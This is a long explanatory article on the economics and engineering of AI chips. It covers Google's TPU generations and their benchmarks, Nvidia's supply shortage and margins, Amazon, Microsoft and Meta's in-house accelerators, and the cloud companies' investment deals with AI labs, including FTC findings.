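CUDA works only on Nvidia's GPUs, but a simple kernel is easy to translate into OpenCL, a language that runs on several companies' chips. According to *OCCA* (2014), most translations from CUDA kernels to OpenCL require little more than swapping one set of terms for another. Kernels tuned for speed are harder to move. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, whereas AMD's data-centre GPUs use groups of 64. A kernel whose threads exchange values within a group of 32 may give wrong answers on an AMD chip, so someone who understands both chips has to rewrite it.

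The compiler can also affect speed when the code is correct. Particle physicists rewrote a program that reconstructs the paths of particles, using several tools meant to make code portable between chips. *Exploring code portability solutions for HEP with a particle tracking test code* (2024) found that most versions came close to the speed of native CUDA on an Nvidia A100. With two of the tools, Alpaka and Kokkos, the program ran about 30% slower unless the physicists set by hand how many threads to launch and how to group them. In *Application of performance portability solutions for GPUs and many-core CPUs* (2024), versions written with two other tools were significantly slower than CUDA. The physicists had not identified the cause, though one version executed many more instructions. All these tests ran on Nvidia hardware, so the slowdowns came from making the code portable rather than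 from changing chips.

Debugging takes longer too, because programmers lose the tools and error messages they know. Even correct code can give slightly different results on two working chips, because the chips may add the same numbers in different orders. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. A chip that then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, but a chip that does the subtraction first gets 1. In a training run with billions of such sums, an engineer has to work out whether a difference is harmless rounding or a mistake in the new kernel.

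Porting a large scientific program by hand can take months, according to *Kaizen* (2026). This is one reason developers now use AI models to help. Someone who used only a framework's standard operations had far less to do, because the framework's developers did the porting, but only for chips with enough users to justify the effort.

### Google's voice-search estimate

Google began its chip programme to limit the future cost of running its own services. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) recounts that engineers had discussed special AI hardware since 2006 but kept deciding against it, because the few programs that needed it could use spare capacity in Google's data centres practically free. That changed in 2013, when a projection showed that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, Google's speech-recognition neural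 networks would require it to double its data centres, which would be very expensive with ordinary processors.

Google designed a new chip, the TPU, so that it could offer its existing users an extra feature without building a second set of data centres. It aimed for ten times as much work per dollar as GPUs could do. The TPU would only run trained models, and Google kept buying GPUs for training. The company was not yet defending its search business against chatbots.

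The project started with FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, but the team dropped them because they could not compete with GPUs. Microsoft stayed with FPGAs and installed them widely from 2015 in a system called Catapult. Its FPGAs could switch between jobs such as search and networking, but getting the best speed from them meant writing long programs in a hardware-design language. Jouppi and colleagues' own rough comparison put the TPU far ahead of Catapult on image networks.

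Google designed and built the TPU and had it running in data centres within 15 months. In *An in-depth look at Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU)* (Sato and Young, 2017), technical lead Norman Jouppi recalled that the team was building the chip before Google had finished hiring its members. To save time, the engineers put the TPU on a card that fitted Google's existing servers and had each server's main processor send it instructions.

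### How a systolic array multiplies

In each layer of a neural network, every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. An ordinary processor computes this sum by repeatedly fetching numbers from registers, which are small internal stores, multiplying or adding them, and writing the result back. Moving the numbers uses much of the energy. A systolic array saves some of that energy by passing each number directly through a grid of multipliers.

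Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, A and B. The weights are 2 and 4 for output A, and 3 and 1 for output B. For the inputs 5 and 6, the correct answers are:

A = 5 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 34

B = 5 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 21

The array has four cells, each holding one weight. The left column computes A and the right column computes B. The first input of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later. At each step, a cell multiplies its input by its weight, adds any sum arriving from above, sends the new sum down and passes the input to the right. A second pair of inputs, 1 and 2, follows one step behind the first.

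| Step | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight 3) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 2 = 10 | idle | idle | idle |
| 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 10 + 6 × 4 = **34** | idle |
| 3 | idle | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 + 2 × 4 = **10** | 15 + 6 × 1 = **21** |
| 4 | idle | idle | idle | 3 + 2 × 1 = **5** |

The bold numbers are finished outputs, 34 and 21 for the first pair and 10 and 5 for the second. The array read each input from memory once but used it twice, and it never stored a partial sum in memory. The first TPU's array was 256 cells wide and 256 deep, so it used each input 256 times. Its 65,536 cells each performed one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second. Sato and Young calculate that this makes 46 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second, or 92 trillion operations if multiplications and additions are counted separately.

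The cells could be small because they worked with 8-bit whole numbers, which are usually precise enough for inference. The chip also left out most of the hardware that lets a general-purpose processor run any program, and control circuits took up only 2% of its area.

This design wastes capacity when a model's table of weights doesn't divide evenly into tiles the size of the grid. One of Google's language networks used a 600 × 600 table. The TPU covered it with nine 256 × 256 tiles, which had room for about 60% more weights than the table contained. A 512 × 512 array would have needed only four tiles, but each would have taken four times as long, so the whole job would have taken 32 microseconds instead of 18.

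### The first TPU against its contemporaries

Jouppi and colleagues tested the TPU on six programs from Google's services, which represented 95% of the company's neural-network inference. Two were multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network that made up 61% of the work on TPUs in July 2016. Two were recurrent networks for language and speech (29%), and two were convolutional networks for images and similar data (5%). The researchers compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell processor and Nvidia's K80 GPU, which Google also had in its data centres in 2015.

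| How many times better the TPU was | Than Intel's Haswell | Than Nvidia's K80 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, counting the six programs equally | 14.5 | 13.2 |
| Speed, weighted by how much Google used each | 29.2 | 15.3 |
| Work per watt, including the host server | 17 to 34 | 14 to 16 |
| Work per watt, without the host server | 41 to 83 | 25 to 29 |

Speeds are per chip. The averages cover results ranging from 60 times the K80's speed on one program to no advantage on another.

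Much of the TPU's lead came from its ability to answer many requests at once within a strict time limit. Processors run these programs more efficiently when they group requests into large batches, but users then wait longer. For one of the perceptrons, Google's developers required nearly all answers within 7 milliseconds. At about that limit, the K80 could group only 16 requests and answered about 13,500 a second, 37% of its maximum without a limit. The TPU could group 200 and answered 225,000 a second, 80% of its maximum.

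The TPU's main weakness was its slow memory. In the time needed to fetch one byte of weights, the array could perform about 1,350 multiplications. With 200 requests in a batch, the perceptron used each byte only 200 times, which limited it to about 15% of the chip's peak speed, and it reached 13%. Four of the six programs had this problem. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster type of memory would have roughly tripled the TPU's performance, but there had been no time to include it in the design. The chip also used 88% of its full-load power when running at a tenth of full load.

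Google's choice of comparison chips also made the TPU look better. In The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Ian Buck of Nvidia pointed out that the K80's design dated from 2009. It was two generations old when the paper came out, though it did represent the choice Google had faced. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google's 'Cloud TPU' Does Both Training And Inference*, Nvidia also said that its newer P40, a GPU meant for inference, was twice as fast as the TPU when answers had to arrive within 10 milliseconds. The TPU still had nearly twice the P40's peak speed. The Intel results were all for floating-point arithmetic, which is slower than 8-bit arithmetic. If all six programs had gained as much from 8-bit arithmetic as the one Google tried, the TPU's lead over Haswell in work per watt, not counting the host server, would have fallen from 41–83 times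 to 12–24 times.

Google would not publish what it paid for chips, so Jouppi and colleagues used work per watt as a stand-in for work per dollar. Nobody outside the company could check whether the TPU had met its target of ten times a GPU's work per dollar. Even so, a lead this large on the programs it ran every day gave Google a strong reason to build another chip.

### From one chip to 4,096

Google started work on a chip for training in 2014. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging results, so a slow network leaves them waiting. Google therefore designed the new chip, its second TPU, as part of a supercomputer.

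TPU v2, which Google began using in 2017, had built-in links to four neighbouring chips. The chips formed a torus, a grid in which each edge connects to the opposite edge. High-bandwidth memory gave TPU v2 about 20 times the memory speed of the first TPU. The chip also used a new 16-bit number format, bfloat16, which covers the same range as a 32-bit number but with fewer digits of precision. Training needs that range because many of the adjustments to the weights are tiny.

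Committing to a chip design years ahead was already risky. In 2015, while Google was designing its chip, researchers published batch normalisation, a technique that made some networks train up to 14 times faster. It needed many operations that the planned chip handled slowly, so Google's engineers enlarged the part that performed them. If the technique had appeared after the design was final, the chip might have been out of date before it was finished.

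| Generation | First used | Peak per chip (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Chips in the largest system | Peak of that system (quadrillion a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 45 | 256 | 11.5 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1,024 | 126 |
| TPU v4 | 2020 | 275 | 4,096 | 1,126 |

From TPU v2 to v4, peak speed rose about sixfold per chip and almost a hundredfold for the largest system. Most of the system's increase came from connecting more chips.

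In 2017 Nvidia began competing with Google's chips using special AI hardware of its own. Its Volta GPU had "tensor cores", small units for multiplying matrices, and a peak of 120 trillion operations a second. The Next Platform's *First In-Depth Look at Google’s New Second-Generation TPU* noted the big advance on Pascal, the GPU generation of the year before. Volta's peak was also more than twice that of a single new TPU. A Tom's Hardware headline put the TPU 50% ahead of Volta, but that figure matches a comparison between one GPU and a board of four TPUs with a combined peak of 180 trillion operations a second.

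With 4,096 chips, breakdowns became a serious problem. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with one ordinary host computer for every four TPUs, or about 1,000 hosts in all. If each host works 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, all of them are working at the same moment only about 36% of the time. A training job that needs every chip in a fixed grid would be unable to run most of the time.

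Google responded by making the grid of chips reconfigurable. Each rack holds a cube of 64 chips, four along each side, connected by electrical cables. Optical fibres run from the faces of the cube to 48 switches that serve all 64 racks. Inside each switch, tiny mirrors tilt to direct light from one fibre to another. Operators can therefore connect any set of working racks within milliseconds and leave out a broken one, so a job no longer needs neighbouring racks. Google could also start using each rack as soon as it was ready, whereas a TPU v3 system could not be used until all 1,024 chips and their cables had passed their tests.

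Engineers could also fit the shape of the network to the model. Jouppi and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the shape of a 512-chip system and how to divide a language model across it. This made training 2.3 times as fast as with a novice's choices. For training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the search's choices were 1.2 times as fast as an expert's. The optical network accounted for less than 5% of the system's cost and less than 3% of its power.

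The paper estimates that conventional InfiniBand switches might have slowed overall training by only about 10%. The stronger arguments for Google's network were that it kept more chips usable and cost less. These benefits justify designing custom optical switches only if a company runs very large systems.

TPU v4 also had circuits designed for Google's main business. Advertising, search ranking and YouTube rely on recommendation models, which look up words and other items in very large tables. Each chip had four small processors for these lookups, which together took up 5% of its area. Without them, one of Google's internal recommendation models ran five to seven times slower. An outside supplier could have built such circuits, but Google knew its own programs well enough to judge that the circuits were worth the space.

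### TPU v4 against the A100

Nvidia's A100 was a fairer comparison than the K80 had been, because the A100 and TPU v4 both went into service in 2020 and used the same generation of manufacturing. Jouppi and colleagues compared the two chips on MLPerf, an industry benchmark to which each company submits its own results.

| | TPU v4 | Nvidia A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | 275 | 312 |
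| Chip area (square millimetres) | under 600 | 826 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GiB | 80 GiB |
| Training speed on BERT, a language model (A100 = 1) | 1.15 | 1 |
| Training speed on ResNet, an image model (A100 = 1) | 1.67 | 1 |
| Average power on BERT | 197 W | 380 W |
| Average power on ResNet | 206 W | 273 W |

The speeds are for systems of roughly 4,100 chips, and the power figures are for systems of 64. TPU v4 was faster in both tests despite a lower peak speed. One likely reason for its lower power use is its systolic array. A TPU v4 array used each input 128 times, whereas the A100's much smaller multiplying units used each one four times and had to read on-chip memory more often. Jouppi and colleagues could not say how much of the difference this explained.

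Google's lead over Nvidia had shrunk from 15 times the speed of the K80 to less than twice the speed of the A100. The power figures covered only the chips and their memory. Google measured the A100 on machines rented from Microsoft and still gave no price comparison. MLPerf did not yet include training a large language model, although such models made up 31% of training on TPU v4 in October 2022.

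Nvidia announced the A100's successor, the H100, in 2022. Jouppi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because the big clouds did not yet offer it, and because a newer TPU would be the right chip to compare it with. Google usually published careful papers after a chip had been in service for some time. The researchers concede that a company selling chips might have to release figures much earlier.

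A bigger risk for Google was that AI models would change after the design was fixed. Recurrent networks made up 29% of inference on the first TPU in 2016, but only 2% of training on TPU v4 in October 2022. By then 57% of that training was for transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that today's chatbots use. Special circuits for recurrent networks would have been largely useless. TPU v4 suited transformers because they also consist mostly of large matrix multiplications. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, trained for 50 days at 57.8% of the hardware's peak speed. Google had started designing TPU v4 two years before OpenAI published GPT-3, so its fit with large language models was partly luck.

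### XLA, TensorFlow, JAX and the rise of PyTorch

A TPU cannot run CUDA kernels, so Google had to supply all the software itself. Its researchers described models in TensorFlow, a framework Google made public in 2015. TensorFlow recorded the calculation as a graph of operations, which the XLA compiler turned into instructions for a TPU.

Because XLA worked on the whole graph, it could combine steps. Suppose a model multiplies two matrices and then replaces every negative result with zero. If the steps run separately, the chip writes all the results to memory, reads them back and writes them again. XLA can merge the two steps so each result goes to memory only once. Google found that merging steps made programs on TPU v2 1.8 to 6.3 times as fast. In late 2018 Google released JAX, which let researchers write code in the style of Python's standard numerical library and still have XLA compile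 it.

Google's measurements from 2019 show how much a chip's performance depended on software. On benchmark programs that both companies had tuned, TPU v3 ran 1.8 times as fast as TPU v2, and Nvidia's Volta ran 1.9 times as fast. On six of Google's own programs, TPU v3 kept the same advantage over TPU v2, but Volta ran only 0.4 times as fast as TPU v2. Volta was slower there because Google's programmers worked on TPUs every day and had little reason to adapt their code to the GPU's fast 16-bit arithmetic. Google had become tied to its own chips much as other companies were tied to CUDA, and by 2022 it did over 90% of its training on TPUs.

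Outside Google, researchers were moving to PyTorch, a framework that Facebook released in early 2017. It ran each line of a program immediately, so a researcher could print a value halfway through or stop at the line that failed. Early TensorFlow made users build the entire graph of computations before running anything, and errors were often hard to trace. Google made immediate execution TensorFlow's default in 2019, but by then, at the leading AI conferences, most papers that named a framework used PyTorch. OpenAI adopted PyTorch as its standard in January 2020.

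PyTorch's developers wrote and tested it mainly for Nvidia's GPUs. A version for TPUs existed, but it had to collect PyTorch's operations into a graph for XLA, and a change in the size of the data could trigger a slow recompilation. Google had rented TPUs to outside customers since 2018. A customer whose model came from a published PyTorch project could run it on a rented GPU the same day, but might need weeks of engineering to get good speed from a TPU. It is hard to know how many customers Google lost this way, because some would have avoided a chip available from only one cloud anyway. The loss of TensorFlow's lead did little damage inside Google, but it affected how many TPUs the company could hope to rent out, and so how widely it could spread the cost of designing them.

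### Amazon starts with ordinary servers

Amazon came to AI chips through its business of renting out servers. In early 2015 it bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, reportedly for about $350 million. Annapurna's first job was to make Amazon's existing servers more productive. A cloud server's main processor normally spends part of its time keeping customers apart and handling their network traffic and storage. With a system called Nitro, completed in 2017, Amazon moved that work to separate cards with Annapurna's chips. If the work had taken up a tenth of a processor's capacity, moving it would let Amazon rent out 11% more capacity.

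Amazon then introduced a main processor, Graviton, in 2018 as an alternative to Intel's and AMD's server chips, and released its successor a year later. Amazon advertised up to 40% better performance for the price than its comparable Intel-based servers. It licensed the processor cores from Arm, the British company whose designs run most smartphones, and TSMC manufactured the chips. Much server software already worked on Arm processors or needed only recompiling, so customers could switch without rewriting their programs.

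Graviton gave Amazon practice in most of what an AI chip would require. The Annapurna team learned to take a large processor from design through TSMC's factories to thousands of servers. Amazon learned to sell the use of its own chip beside a supplier's, at a lower price. But Amazon got no practice in building a software base from nothing, because Arm and its many users had already built one.

Amazon announced its first AI chip, Inferentia, at the same 2018 conference as Graviton and began renting it out a year later. Like the first TPU, Inferentia only ran models that had already been trained, and one of its first major uses was also speech. In 2020 Amazon said it had moved most of the processing for Alexa, its voice assistant, from GPUs to Inferentia. It reported 30% lower costs and 25% shorter delays in generating Alexa's speech. Customers had to prepare their models with Neuron, a compiler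 and set of tools that Amazon wrote for the chip.

The first Trainium, a chip for training, followed the same pattern. Amazon announced it in December 2020 and promised that training would cost up to 50% less than on similar GPU servers. Neuron accepted models written in PyTorch by using XLA, the compiler developed alongside Google's TPUs. Google had made XLA public, so Amazon could build on it, but Amazon still had to write the part that produced instructions for its own chip.

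Amazon published much less evidence than Google. Its claims compared the rental prices of servers in its own cloud, and Amazon set both prices. A saving of 50% for customers could reflect a cheaper chip, a smaller profit on Trainium or a larger one on Nvidia's GPUs. Trainium became generally available in October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Amazon had planned, built and priced it for customers who mainly wanted to spend less on training.

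## 2022 to 2024: the chip shortage after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's managers saw it as a threat to search and declared a "code red", according to Grant and Metz of The New York Times. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help (Tabahriti, *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*). By April 2023 Google was also worried about search on phones. Fortune (2023) reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its devices, a contract worth about $3 billion a year.

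Google had been designing AI chips for nearly a decade, and its researchers had introduced the transformer. OpenAI had no chips or data centres of its own, so it trained its models on Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for its exclusive use in 2020. Owning chips and data centres had not helped Google release a popular chatbot first, but it may have helped Google recover, because it could train its Gemini models on TPUs while other companies were waiting for Nvidia. In December 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the alarm over Gemini 3, according to Goldman (2025).

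### Why there were too few H100s

Nvidia's newest GPU, the H100, reached the market just as ChatGPT did. Large technology companies and start-ups all wanted it at once, and by August 2023 the widely read post *Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023) had discussed whether GPU supply was holding back AI as a whole. In late 2023, analysts at the bank UBS estimated the wait for an H100 at eight to eleven months.

Renting AI chips was hard too. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, describes waits of several months to rent them from the major clouds in late 2023. One developer said it was "literally not possible to get access" without an existing contract or payment in advance. One large cloud company acknowledged in an internal document that it was turning away start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods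 and could not sign long contracts.

The main bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins a finished processor to its memory. The H100 reads data from stacks of high-bandwidth memory through thousands of very fine wires, packed too closely for an ordinary circuit board. TSMC therefore mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon that contains the wiring, then attaches the silicon to a base that connects to the board. It calls this method CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. HotHardware's *TSMC Candidly Explains Why It Can't Keep Up* notes that large data-centre GPUs could hardly reach the memory speeds they need without CoWoS or a similar method.

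In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed the shortage on packaging capacity, saying "It is not the shortage of AI chips". Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reported that the company could meet about 80% of demand and expected to take 18 months to catch up. Nvidia's Charlie Boyle had also blamed packaging a month earlier, saying that Nvidia had not misjudged demand and that TSMC could make enough of the processors themselves, according to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023). Both companies had an interest in describing the problem as temporary, but the wait for chips did shorten, to three to four months by February 2024 according to UBS.

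Memory was another weak point. In July 2023, SK Hynix was the only company shipping the type of memory used in the H100 in volume, and it had over 95% of the market, according to 3D InCites (2023). Samsung and Micron were still trying to catch up.

A cloud company could not escape this bottleneck by designing its own chip, because TSMC packaged almost everyone's AI processors with CoWoS. But a company with its own design could place its own packaging orders instead of depending on how many GPUs Nvidia allocated to it. Google already had a chip in production, but Microsoft and Meta had none that could replace many GPUs.

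### Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's fiscal years end in late January, so fiscal 2023 ended about two months after ChatGPT appeared and fiscal 2025 covers most of 2024.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $27.0 billion | $60.9 billion | $130.5 billion |
| Gross margin | 56.9% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| Net income | $4.4 billion | $29.8 billion | $72.9 billion |
| Direct customers with at least 10% of revenue | None | One (13%) | Three (12%, 11% and 11%) |

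The financial figures for the last two years come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2025 Results*, and Quartz reported the customer shares from the chip company's annual filing.

Gross margin is the share of the price left after the direct cost of making the product. At a margin of 56.9%, customers paid about $2.30 for every dollar Nvidia spent making its products, and at 75% they paid $4. Scarcity explains only part of the increase. Nvidia had taken large charges for unsold stock in fiscal 2023, which lowered that year's margin; the year before, it was 64.9%. Data-centre products, which are more profitable than gaming cards, also became a larger share of sales. The margin then began to slip as Nvidia started making Blackwell, its next generation of chips. Nvidia (2025) reported 73.0% for the last quarter of fiscal 2025, down from 76.0% a year earlier.

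Nvidia's customer shares don't always show who ends up with the chips, because many of its direct customers are distributors or companies that assemble servers for others. Nvidia estimated that a single indirect customer, buying through such firms, accounted for about 19% of its revenue in fiscal 2024. Analysts at UBS thought it was Microsoft. Large cloud companies together made up about half of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

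Nvidia's margin rose as its customers became more concentrated, because another buyer was waiting for every chip. Normally, a supplier that depends on a few large customers has to give them better prices. Nvidia's customer concentration has since increased, and two direct customers made up 22% and 14% of revenue in fiscal 2026, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

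### What dependence on Nvidia meant

An H100 typically sold for between $25,000 and $40,000 in 2023. Nvidia still had more orders than chips, so it had to decide who would get them first, and early delivery could be worth as much to a buyer as a large discount. If a cloud company could rent out an H100 for $4 an hour and keep it busy 80% of the time, waiting six more months for the chip would cost it about $14,000 in rent, nearly half the price of a $30,000 GPU. The company might recover some of that later, but by then newer chips would have pushed rents down.

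In its July 2023 annual report, Microsoft named GPUs for the first time among the supplies its data centres depended on. In February 2024 Jensen Huang told investors that Nvidia tried to allocate chips fairly and avoided sending them to customers whose data centres were not ready. This rule left Nvidia to judge which customers were ready.

Nvidia also supported new competitors to its largest customers. In April 2023 it invested in CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that had become a neocloud. CoreWeave obtained H100s early, and in August it borrowed $2.3 billion using its GPUs as collateral. The shortage led even Microsoft, one of the world's largest cloud companies, to rent Nvidia GPUs from this much smaller company. Microsoft accounted for 35% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024, according to CoreWeave's share prospectus.

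There were ordinary commercial reasons for this, as CoreWeave built quickly and specialised in the kind of system Nvidia wanted to sell. But Nvidia also gained buyers who would pay full price and had no chips of their own to promote, which strengthened its position in talks with the hyperscalers.

Nvidia entered the cloud business more directly in March 2023, when it announced DGX Cloud. It rented GPU servers back from cloud companies, added its own software and support, and sold the package to businesses from $36,999 a month for eight GPUs. The cloud company still earned rent, but Nvidia dealt with the customer and set the price. Oracle was the first to take part, and Microsoft and Google agreed to follow. Amazon refused at first. Dave Brown, who ran its server-rental business, told Reuters in June 2023 that the business model did not make much sense for Amazon, but the company joined that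 November.

These investments and services are well documented, but the evidence that Nvidia used its control of supply to punish customers is much weaker. Jonathan Ross, the chief executive of the rival chip company Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that buyers feared Nvidia would delay their orders if it learned they were talking to competitors. Ross was trying to sell to those same buyers and did not name any whose orders had been late. French competition officials raided Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and the American press reported a year later that the Justice Department was looking into its sales practices. Nvidia replied that it "wins on merit" and that customers could choose whatever suited them. Neither inquiry had led to charges by the end of 2024. The fear alone could still influence buyers, since a company waiting for chips has little reason to test whether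 the threat is real.

### Microsoft and Meta start late

Microsoft announced its first AI accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, ten years after Google's voice-search estimate. It had spent much of that decade on FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips in its Catapult system. The Information reported that work on Maia 100 had begun in 2019. Microsoft also had to design new server boards, which were too wide for its existing racks. Its data centres were not built for liquid cooling, so it had to design a separate cooling unit to stand beside each rack.

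TSMC manufactured Maia 100 on a process as advanced as those used for other leading chips of the time, and Microsoft planned to use the chip for its Copilot assistants and for running OpenAI's models. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to refine and test the design. The chip's clearest weakness was its memory, which held 64 gigabytes and delivered 1.8 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.35 terabytes a second for an H100. To generate one token for one user, a chip has to read all of the model's weights. If the weights fill 50 gigabytes, this takes at least 28 milliseconds on Maia 100 and 15 on an H100, which limits them to about 36 and 67 tokens a second. Serving many users together produces more tokens from each read, but the slower memory remains a handicap.

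The Information reported in 2025 that Microsoft's engineers had planned Maia 100 mainly for image processing, before large language models became the main use for such chips, and that the company used it largely for internal tests. The outlet also reported that late design changes, too few staff and high turnover had delayed the chip's successor. Microsoft presented Maia as an addition to its chip supply and announced more Nvidia and AMD systems on the same day.

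Meta had started earlier, developing a custom inference chip to take over some of the AI work that it had for years run mostly on ordinary processors. Reuters reported that the chip did badly in a small trial and that Meta cancelled its wider use in 2022, then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. Meta had to pause and redesign several data centres because GPUs use more power and give off more heat, and the new clusters needed 24 to 32 times as much networking capacity as the old ones.

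In May 2023 Meta described the first generation of its MTIA chip (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), which it had designed in 2020. The chip used only 25 watts and was meant for the recommendation models that choose posts and advertisements. It was efficient on small and medium-sized models but fell behind GPUs on the most complex ones, partly because its software was less mature. A second version followed in April 2024, and Meta said the new chip was already running recommendation models in its data centres.

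MTIA could replace some GPUs in Meta's main business but could not train Meta's language models. In January 2024, Mark Zuckerberg said the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, which would cost more than $10 billion at $30,000 each. Years of chip design had so far done little to reduce Meta's dependence on Nvidia for its fastest-growing work.

### Buying a share of the labs

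The cloud companies also protected themselves by investing in the labs whose models customers wanted. The investor typically received shares and the right to offer the models to its own customers. The lab received money and computing power, and promised to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud.

FTC staff call this "circular spending". Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on that company's computing. If the computing costs $2.5 billion to provide, the cloud company spends $2.5 billion to get shares priced at $4 billion, and also reports $4 billion in cloud revenue. One company wrote in an internal document that if the lab failed, it would at least recover its spending on equipment by renting the machines to others or using them itself. The documents suggested that several of the companies viewed the investment and the cloud contract as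 linked, although one cloud company had claimed publicly that different teams negotiated them.

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Lab's cloud commitment at that time | Terms by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions"; Microsoft long the exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI can sell through any cloud; it agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of computing |
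| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion | $18 billion invested; commitment of at least $110 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Option to buy $10 billion of shares; commitment of at least $121.3 billion |

**Microsoft's deal with OpenAI** began with a $1 billion investment in 2019, when OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. The companies confirmed this in 2023. Microsoft also obtained rights to OpenAI's technology. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said Microsoft could continue the work alone: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". But Microsoft kept relying on OpenAI's models for its main AI products.

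The exclusivity weakened as OpenAI's need for computing grew. In January 2025 the companies replaced it with a right of first refusal, which let Microsoft match other offers of new capacity. That right ended in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a more conventional company. Microsoft held a stake of about 27% afterwards, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Another amendment in April 2026 lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, and new products still appear on its cloud first unless it cannot or will not support them. OpenAI will continue to pay Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to an overall cap, according to the news site Index.vn.

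By then Amazon had also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Business customers could get OpenAI's models from companies other than Microsoft, so Microsoft had lost some of what it first paid for, but its stake in OpenAI had become far more valuable.

**Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic** were not exclusive in the same way, because Anthropic took money from both. In September 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. When Amazon doubled its investment to $8 billion in November 2024, Anthropic named Amazon its primary training partner and promised to use Trainium chips for future models. This gave Amazon a demanding customer for a chip that few others had adopted, and Anthropic's engineers worked with Annapurna on later versions.

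The sums have since grown much larger. Amazon has invested $18 billion, and Anthropic's commitment to Amazon's cloud runs until April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Sean (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes the minimums in its cloud commitments whether or not it uses the computing. Microsoft, the third cloud provider, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and now has a $44.9 billion commitment from it. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

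These investments bring little formal control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share sale projected those stakes after the sale, generally without votes. Rijo also found a 12% cap on Amazon's stake in the attached contracts, so the 12% and 14.7% figures presumably count different shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". The shares generally gain votes if these holders sell them to an unrelated buyer.

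The cloud companies' influence comes more from the computing and customers they provide. Sales through cloud marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, compared with 11% in 2023. The companies' investments have also risen in value. Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, though the gain brought in no cash, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

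These deals can be read as supporting either side of the argument about what matters most in AI. The labs accepted the cloud companies' terms because they could not otherwise get enough computing power. But companies with their own data centres, chips and AI researchers would not have paid billions for another firm's models if they had thought good models were easy to make.

### What the FTC found

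In January 2024 the FTC ordered the five companies to hand over documents about the three partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff had evidence only up to September 2024 and blacked out many names and figures, so readers often can't tell which company a finding describes.

One cloud company saw its partnership as a way to keep a major lab from training its models only on a competitor's chips. One participant estimated that designing chips together had given customers more performance for their money. Another company valued the information it received about a lab's plans, which it called a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Such information is useful to a company that has to settle its chip designs years ahead.

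The partnerships also gave some cloud companies unusual access to AI labs they competed with. One received its partner's weekly revenue figures and news about the partner's customers. One could train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and planned to do so. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. In at least one case, the lab could not release a new model on its own service before the model was available on the partner's cloud, or offer a substantially better version on its own service.

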